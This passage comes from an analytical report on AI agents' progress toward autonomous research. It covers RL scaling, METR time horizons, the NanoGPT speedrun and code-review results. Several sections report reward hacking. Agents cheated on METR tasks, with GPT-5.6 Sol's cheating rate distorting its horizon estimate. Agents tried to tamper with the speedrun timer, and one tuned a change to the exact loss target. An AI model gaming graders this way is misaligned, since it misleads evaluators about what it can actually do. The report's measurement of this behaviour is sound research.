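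The team tested this explanation by keeping agents that had levelled off closer to their earlier behaviour at each update. The agents immediately started improving again. When the researchers loosened the restriction, performance fell back to the old plateau. Running more copies of the simulation in parallel also helps, because a larger batch contains less noise and the agent changes less for each unit of experience. In a family of physics puzzles called Kinetix, agents trained with the standard set-up levelled off within ten billion steps and then got worse. With more than a million parallel environments on 128 graphics processors, agents kept improving up to a trillion steps.

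Beukman and colleagues studied only tasks with frequent rewards, whereas a language model fixing software may get one score after hours of work. But they cite research on language models in which larger batches also raised the final level of performance. So an RL run that levels off has not necessarily reached the limit of RL. Engineers may be able to improve it further by adjusting the difficulty, adding variety or reducing the noise, but none of these changes provides a way to grade work that nobody knows how to score.

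### The plan to practise on existing software

Some people in the industry expect a much larger jump once the training environments are varied enough. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare RL in 2025 with language models before OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers then fine-tuned a separate model for each task, whereas GPT-3, trained on a huge and varied body of text, could pick up many tasks from a few examples. They predict the same change in RL once companies train across thousands of diverse environments. The essay comes from Mechanize, which builds such environments and so has a commercial interest in the prediction.

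Barnett and colleagues use task-time, the time people would take to do the same tasks, to measure how much practice models need. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, that is about six years of continuous work. Its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ operations. An RL stage that used as much compute as a frontier pretraining run would need about a thousand times more operations, and therefore about 6,000 years of task-time if developers reused tasks at the same rate. Allowing for uncertainty about that rate, Barnett and colleagues estimate around 10,000 years.

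Writing so many tasks from scratch would be impractical, so Mechanize proposes replication training. The agent gets a detailed specification of an existing program, such as an encryption tool, and has to write a program that behaves in exactly the same way. A grader can then give both programs the same inputs and compare the outputs. A large program might take a person months to copy. An agent would have to follow long instructions precisely, notice its earlier mistakes and keep working when the program only looks finished.

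Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are hard to write and that programmers rarely need an exact copy of existing software. They also doubt that replication training would lead to full automation, because excellent coders would not necessarily be competent at management or at planning outside software. It would also be limited as training for research, because the specification already contains most of the important decisions, so an agent would mostly practice carrying out plans and rarely have to choose one. Such training would suit OpenAI's research intern much better than its automated researcher.

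### Buying practice

Replication training would also have to be cheap. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks that each take a person eight hours. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, that many tasks would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. They put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 at around $19 billion.

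Environments vary widely in price. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost. Sellers charge four or five times as much for exclusive use.

Those prices complicate the advice to buy variety, because the most useful kind is also the most expensive. He and his colleagues calculated that, for their small training runs, a genuinely new repository or app was the best purchase only if it cost less than about $40. Above that, the money was better spent on generating more tasks. The threshold would be different for a frontier company, which gets far more value from a successful run.

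Good training environments are harder to get than large numbers of them. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether contractors had asked a language model to do it. One researcher complained of many buggy, hastily generated website copies that were useless for training. Graders usually need many rounds of testing before agents stop finding ways to cheat. One founder said that the constraint on revenue was producing more tasks at the required quality.

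AI systems can take over some of this production. He and colleagues mixed real and AI-generated practice in different proportions to find the point where results fell 5% below those from real practice alone. That point came at about nine generated environments for each real one, about three generated tasks for each real one, and only 1.4 generated trajectories for each real one. The team's explanation is that running an environment made of code exposes many of its errors, whereas trajectories, which are a model's own attempts, can repeat its biases unchecked.

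The market also favours work that is easy to score. Around the start of 2026, interviewees expected rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, because these are valuable and measurable. Some environments cover AI research, including contests to train a small model quickly, but those have a clear score too. If the grading-limit hypothesis is right, companies could buy a much wider variety of environments and still give their agents little practice in research judgement.

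### Are better environments already part of the trend?

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt disputes the argument that, because companies had so far trained on poor environments, progress would suddenly jump once they got good ones. He replies that companies had been improving their environments all along, and that this probably drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would slow down without the next one.

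One objection is that companies may have only just begun to take environments seriously. He answers that they would then be moving effort away from other work that was nearly as useful, so the overall pace would change little. Another is that companies may have been making serious mistakes in their training runs and would soon stop. He expects the mistakes to continue because companies are always moving to larger runs and new clusters, and he estimates that even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress.

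Another objection is that OpenAI had found a better way to verify answers, which helped its model reach gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt thought the advance was probably real but worth less than three months of progress in agentic software engineering. He noted that Google DeepMind did about as well at the same contest, probably without this method.

The objection most relevant to autonomous research is that AI systems will soon build high-quality environments for themselves. Greenblatt agrees that this could create a feedback loop, but he expects it to develop gradually, because models would help people make mediocre environments long before they could make good ones alone. He guessed that models might be about three years away from making environments mostly on their own. His argument assumes there is no sharp threshold, though he allows that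 there could be one.

Greenblatt expected environments to contribute to progress for years, and estimated that $1 billion would buy a million of them at $1,000 each. But he argues that a forecaster who extends the existing trend and then adds a bonus for better environments counts their contribution twice.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. He would have predicted that the ECI would jump above its trend, but it did not. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic does look like a departure from a steady pace, but we can't tell from it alone whether better environments were responsible.

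### When RL takes much of the compute

RL might have contributed so much since 2024 because it started with a small share of training compute. If RL takes up 1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. If it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A company can make the early increases quickly, but after that RL can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute.

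Toby Ord adds that RL uses compute inefficiently. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from giving a finished model 100 times as much compute for its answers. He had described a likely reason in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). An agent in RL may write tens of thousands of tokens and get one score at the end, whereas a model in pretraining gets feedback on every token. Ord estimates that this reduces the information gained per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

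He concluded that scaling RL further would soon become impractical. Future gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the model. The version of his essay titled *How Well Does RL Scale?* adds that growth in pretraining compute had also stalled, so he expected less progress from compute overall.

In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls fast and that there is little data on how RL scales. In small-model experiments by He and colleagues, extra attempts at the same tasks brought the lowest returns, while more varied environments raised success with almost no extra compute. A company that added variety along with compute might therefore do better than Ord's figure, though experiments on models this small can't show by how much.

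By 2026, RL was no longer a small addition for some developers. In January of that year, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) still attributed major gains to increases in RL compute. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model.

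AI progress as a whole didn't slow in 2026, judging by the ECI and METR's estimate for Anthropic. A slowdown should have begun to appear that year if RL's growing share of compute were enough to cause one. But Ord's forecast assumed that pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly again in 2026, so gains from pretraining could have hidden a slowdown in RL.

Judging by Anthropic's compute figures, the limit may also be further away than the argument implies. Most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations in total. If that total includes RL, the company could have made its RL runs several times larger without needing a training run bigger than any before it. The returns to RL can be measured more cleanly with Cursor's Composer, because Cursor reportedly increased RL twentyfold on the same pretrained base. Comparing versions that share a base on tasks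 they were not trained on would separate the effect of RL from that of better pretraining.

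## Task length as a measure of autonomy

OpenAI's research intern is meant to handle tasks that take a person several days, and an autonomous researcher would have to handle tasks that take months. METR's time horizons place existing agents on the same scale. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the agent has an even chance of completing. It indicates how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

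### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the harder ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

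METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it relies mostly on expert estimates.

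Each agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. The last step is to fit a logistic curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, since the probability is one half when *t* = *h*. The slope, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β separately for each agent. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the other figure that METR publishes:

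80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, lists the 80% horizon as about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.595, since 719 × (1/4)^(1/0.595) is about 70.

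The 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. With this β, predicted success is 98% on a one-minute task, 74% on a two-hour task, 50% on a twelve-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. If β were 1, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be about three hours.

Some of that shallowness comes from the method. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by flattening. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from twelve hours to nine even though the results were strictly better.

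The corrected figures for recent models, as Metavert lists them, are below. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

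Opus 4.6 has a much longer 50% horizon than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals are wide enough that either ranking could be wrong. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, and that a graph built on it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. The 80% horizons have grown about as fast as the 50% ones, so the choice of threshold has little effect on the trend, but it greatly affects how much work somebody could hand over without checking it.

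An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only part of what makes it hard for an agent.

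### The trend from 2019 to 2026

The 50% horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, with 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR found that the doubling time for horizons since 2019 was unchanged at 196 days, though it had no new measurements for the oldest models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in horizons from nearly fivefold a year to sevenfold.

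Most of the change came from the tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but the revision shows that a reasonable change of tasks can alter the measured pace by a fifth even when the models stay the same.

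Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through most of this range between GPT-4 (under 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour), so some of the growth in those years was easier than it looked. This can't explain the twelvefold growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, which took about a year.

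Forecasts also depend on the pace. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon instead doubles every 131 days from Opus 4.6's level, it reaches one month in mid-2027. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, but predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 as RL grows to a sizeable share of compute.

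### Running out of tasks

METR could not easily have detected such a slowdown with the 1.1 suite, because it had few tasks hard enough for the best models. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and according to Metavert only five take 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours, and the other lengths are estimates. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the expanded suite nearly saturated.

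METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. It added the result to its public chart in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The 17.4-hour figure in the data file is thus mostly a projection from shorter tasks. The lower end of the confidence interval, 8.5 hours, is more informative and still longer than the estimates for most earlier models.

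Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can change the result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the removed tasks included a few machine-learning ones on which the model had done very well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised those tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the estimate is.

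Cheating caused a bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

- Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
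- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

None of these rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it did not do. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

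METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI R&D. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be sound, but METR assumed that the trend had continued, so the conclusion can't be evidence that it did. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

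Reward hacking affected more than one model. Metavert cites an earlier METR report in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. The problem therefore affects the longest tasks, where METR has the least data.

Measuring how much an agent helps a person is one way around the shortage of long tasks. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design avoids the task suite's ceiling, because a script can usually be made a little faster. But a computer can measure running time, so the experiment still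 tests the kind of work agents do best.

### Whether the tasks and testers are representative

Longer tasks would not answer the objections of the writer Nathan Witkin. His *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's results tell us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR measured their length by timing a very small, biased sample of its own peers.

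The human sample is a weakness. On the longer tasks in the original study, METR collected 558 attempts by people, and only 286 succeeded. METR based the task lengths on the successes alone, which leaves out people who would have needed longer but gave up. Most of the participants had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human times matters by carrying it through the whole calculation. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too,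 so the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

The argument fails if the error changes with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, METR's time estimates for the long tasks would be too short, and it would have understated the growth in horizons.

METR largely agrees with Witkin about the tasks. It says they differ from ordinary work in several ways: software can score them automatically, they involve no other people or agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues tested whether such differences affect the trend by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

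This is a good reply to the claim that progress is confined to the tidiest problems. It doesn't settle the question for research, because even the messiest tasks in the study were scored automatically. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole, which matters for whether a team could use the code.

METR's testers also start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would, whereas most professionals know their own projects well. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If that ratio held more widely, a twelve-hour task on METR's scale would take someone who knew the project well roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

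In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from company data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. In October 2026, OpenAI put its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks at only 46%. This figure doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's chart. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, much of the gap could come from that prior knowledge. Reading a twelve-hour horizon as a day and a half of a senior researcher's work would still be a serious mistake.

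### Longer tasks and wider abilities

In follow-up work on other domains, METR found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in every domain kept doubling every 131 days, a domain with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's would be about two years and five months behind, and wider automation would be mostly a matter of waiting.

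The transfer hypothesis predicts parallel growth, but this could also happen without much transfer. Companies have been building practice tasks for many kinds of work at once, and each domain could improve because of its own environments and graders. The measured domains are also a selected sample, because METR can calculate a horizon only where it has tasks with known human times and a way to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. This excludes much of the work that would best distinguish transfer from a grading limit.

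In November 2026, METR tried to include some of this work by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

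In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this task is closer to the work of an autonomous researcher than anything in the 1.1 suite. But many evaluations designed by people are also useless, so the result would be more informative if we knew how often researchers succeed at the same task. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

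The time-horizon trend is therefore strong evidence that agents can complete increasingly long, well-specified software tasks, but weaker evidence that their abilities are broadening at the same pace. The November results show a gap in judgement, but they do not show whether it is closing, since agents could be far behind on such tasks and still be improving quickly. If METR gives later models the same assignments, and those models do better without having trained on similar ones, that would be much better evidence of transfer than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks.

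## AI agents in a contest to train a small model faster

METR's task suite scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and it ran short of tasks the best agents couldn't do. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, avoids both problems. It scores entries by training time, and there is always a record to beat.

The contest grew out of code that Andrej Karpathy published in early 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the code took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. The rules fix the chips and the target loss, and organisers measure each model's loss on web text kept out of training. Contestants can change the model's design, the code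 that moves data between chips, and the optimiser, which turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. By April 2026 they had set 82 records and brought the time below two minutes, a 33-fold speedup.

Some of the ideas have proved useful in much larger models. Muon, an optimiser introduced in the third record, was later used to train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### Where the improvements came from

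In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together had made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from a paper or a software library accounted for a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the whole 31-fold gain. Much of the gain took little originality. Record 12, for example, gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library.

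Only one of the first 20 records, Muon's, came from an invention, compared with about a third of the later ones. By then contestants had used many of the known techniques, so agents that joined late had fewer easy gains to find.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) gives the gains from three of these systems as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but recent human records looked similar, and four records are too few to show a difference. The public history omits how much people steered the systems, how much compute the systems used, and how often they failed.

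These records were modest, but they were an advance on what agents could do in 2025. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that agents built on leading reasoning models of the time struggled to reproduce records that people had already set, even when given a detailed explanation of the code changes.

### The price of a 1% speedup

In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing agents with people using a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents have tended to do better than people below this budget, because they find the easy improvements quickly, and worse above it, because they run out of improvements to make. If agents stop running out before people do, there will be no such budget, and the measure will no longer apply.

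METR first needed a price for human progress. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. For six of those records, they recalled about 142 hours of work, which had produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or 1% for every 14.5 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind all the records from the code and discussions. The model's average was 10 hours per 1%, but it had underestimated the six records that the contributors described, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. That gave about 16 hours:

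16 hours × $150 an hour = $2,400 for each 1%

METR rounded this to $2,500. The price seems to have stayed fairly steady while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

The true cost of the human records could be much higher. One contributor said he had spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported for the six records. A higher human cost would make the agents look better by comparison.

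### What the agents achieved for $10,000

METR started six models from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. It chose a recent record because, in earlier runs from record 12, Opus 4.7 had openly recalled improvements that people made after that record. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips. When a solution appeared to make progress, METR reran it more than 40 times.

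Much of the progress disappeared. Results vary slightly between training runs, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best will keep some that were only lucky. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the code but gained nothing. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which is roughly what one typical human record adds. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 for the two weakest models to $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

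At $3,300, Opus 4.8 and a person would each have gained about 1.3%. With the full $10,000, a person would have gained about 4% at METR's price, while Opus 4.8 reached only 1.5%. This is partly because METR's harness was wasteful, and experiments took 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much. Even if Opus 4.8 had achieved its 1.5% at no cost, a person could have matched it for about $3,750.

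The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% speedup costs $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The measured speedups are therefore more informative than the dollar figures. METR tested only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the ideas from the two best agents and estimated that about 70% were good enough to merge into the shared code. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, so the usable gains were about 0.9% and 0.5%.

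The maintainer's favourite change came from GPT-5.5, which timed the individual training steps and then rewrote the data-loading code. Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from devoting more of the training to a final stage that uses longer passages of text, which let it cut about 60 steps. But the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings.

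The maintainer rejected some changes as brittle. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped updating part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which saved time but was tuned too closely to that exact number. METR considers this a special case of reward hacking. Agents had also tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that they could not edit.

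### Results from newer models

METR's tests did not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. AI systems have continued to set records in the contest itself. In June, Wang (2026) reported that a system from Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. This 3% improvement is twice what Opus 4.8 achieved, though the report does not include a cost for comparison.

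According to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), contestants had credited AI in five records by August, and these accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. People had been setting records regularly since September 2025, and METR thinks it conceivable that some of them used AI without saying so. METR found no clear acceleration across seven optimisation problems, including this one, although reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. Companies may also be keeping discoveries about training methods secret.

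The best evidence on newer models comes from *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) by Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and training tools. It uses a different track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. But the agents built on methods that people were publishing at the time, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

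In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human result by then was 2,600. The table shows selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours of work | Best result | Days of work | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
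| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 (best harness) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

The runs lasted for different lengths of time, so the 24-hour column gives the fairest comparison. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps at 24 hours. The 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could therefore be due to chance, but Opus 5's lead of 135 steps over Opus 4.8 probably reflects a real improvement.

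These results don't show that Fable 5 could speed up the contest by a similar amount. METR's agents started near the record and had to find something new. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind it, so they could make progress by rediscovering known methods. Some may have learned those methods in training, and all the winning ingredients resembled published work. The newer models are clearly better at this kind of optimisation than the ones METR tested, but their expenditure horizons at the record are unknown. Companies have also released stronger models since August.

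### Choosing what to try

Even with a precise goal, the speedrun's human contributors spend most of their time on ideas that fail. For one record, worth 0.7%, a contributor explored for about 20 hours before finding the idea, then needed three to five hours to tune it. Another, worth 3.1%, came from a list of about 30 ideas that its author tried over three days. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments by a student team before it gained 0.6 seconds. One of METR's interviewees said that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". Contestants can tell from the score whether an idea worked, but they still have to decide which idea to try.

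The grading-limit hypothesis can't fully explain why METR's agents did poorly, because they had a cheap and fairly reliable grader and still ran out of good ideas long before they used up their budget.

Prime Intellect found that almost all the models came up with similar winning ideas, and that the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together. Newer models seem to have become better at telling sound results from unsound ones, which is part of research judgement.

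The runs showed much less sign of progress in originality. None of the 153 produced a fundamentally new method, though Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or the design of the test. A contest that rewards every small gain may discourage bolder ideas.

It is also unclear whether the better experimental habits would transfer to other research. METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun, and practice on the contest could explain some of the improvement. The speed of each test also matters, because an agent can try 650 variants when a training run takes under two minutes, but not when each test requires pretraining a frontier model.

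## Software that passes tests and software that people can use

The speedrun ranks entries by a single number, but most software has no such number. A program has to pass its tests, and then other people have to read it, change it and build on it, often for years. Companies have trained agents more heavily on programming than on most other work, often with unit tests like those for the login bug, so programming is a good place to look for what is still missing once the tests pass.

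The large open-source JavaScript library stdlib needed a function that could cut a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. Computers store many emoji as several characters in a row, so an ordinary cut can leave part of one behind. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the function, and its code passed all 26 tests that a human developer had written. But the agent wrote its own routine for counting such characters instead of using the library's existing function, which would have been shorter. It also added unnecessary checks, broke the project's formatting rules, and didn't write adequate tests or documentation. Reviewers at METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to bring the code up to the project's standard.

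### What reviewers found after the tests had passed

Contributors to open-source projects submit changes as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge each one into the shared code. METR's *Research Update* (2025), the source of the emoji example, compared automatic tests with a broader review of whether a project could merge the code as it stood.

The agent attempted 18 real tasks from two projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. About 38% of the agent's attempts passed the human-written tests, which METR had hidden from it. METR then reviewed 15 pull requests, each for a different task, and judged none ready to merge.

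Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting rules. In one, part of the core function was wrong or missing. METR estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do a whole task. Four is a very small sample, though, and both projects have stricter standards than most.

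METR (2026) later ran a larger comparison, this time having four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark drawn from open-source projects. Five models wrote the code: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

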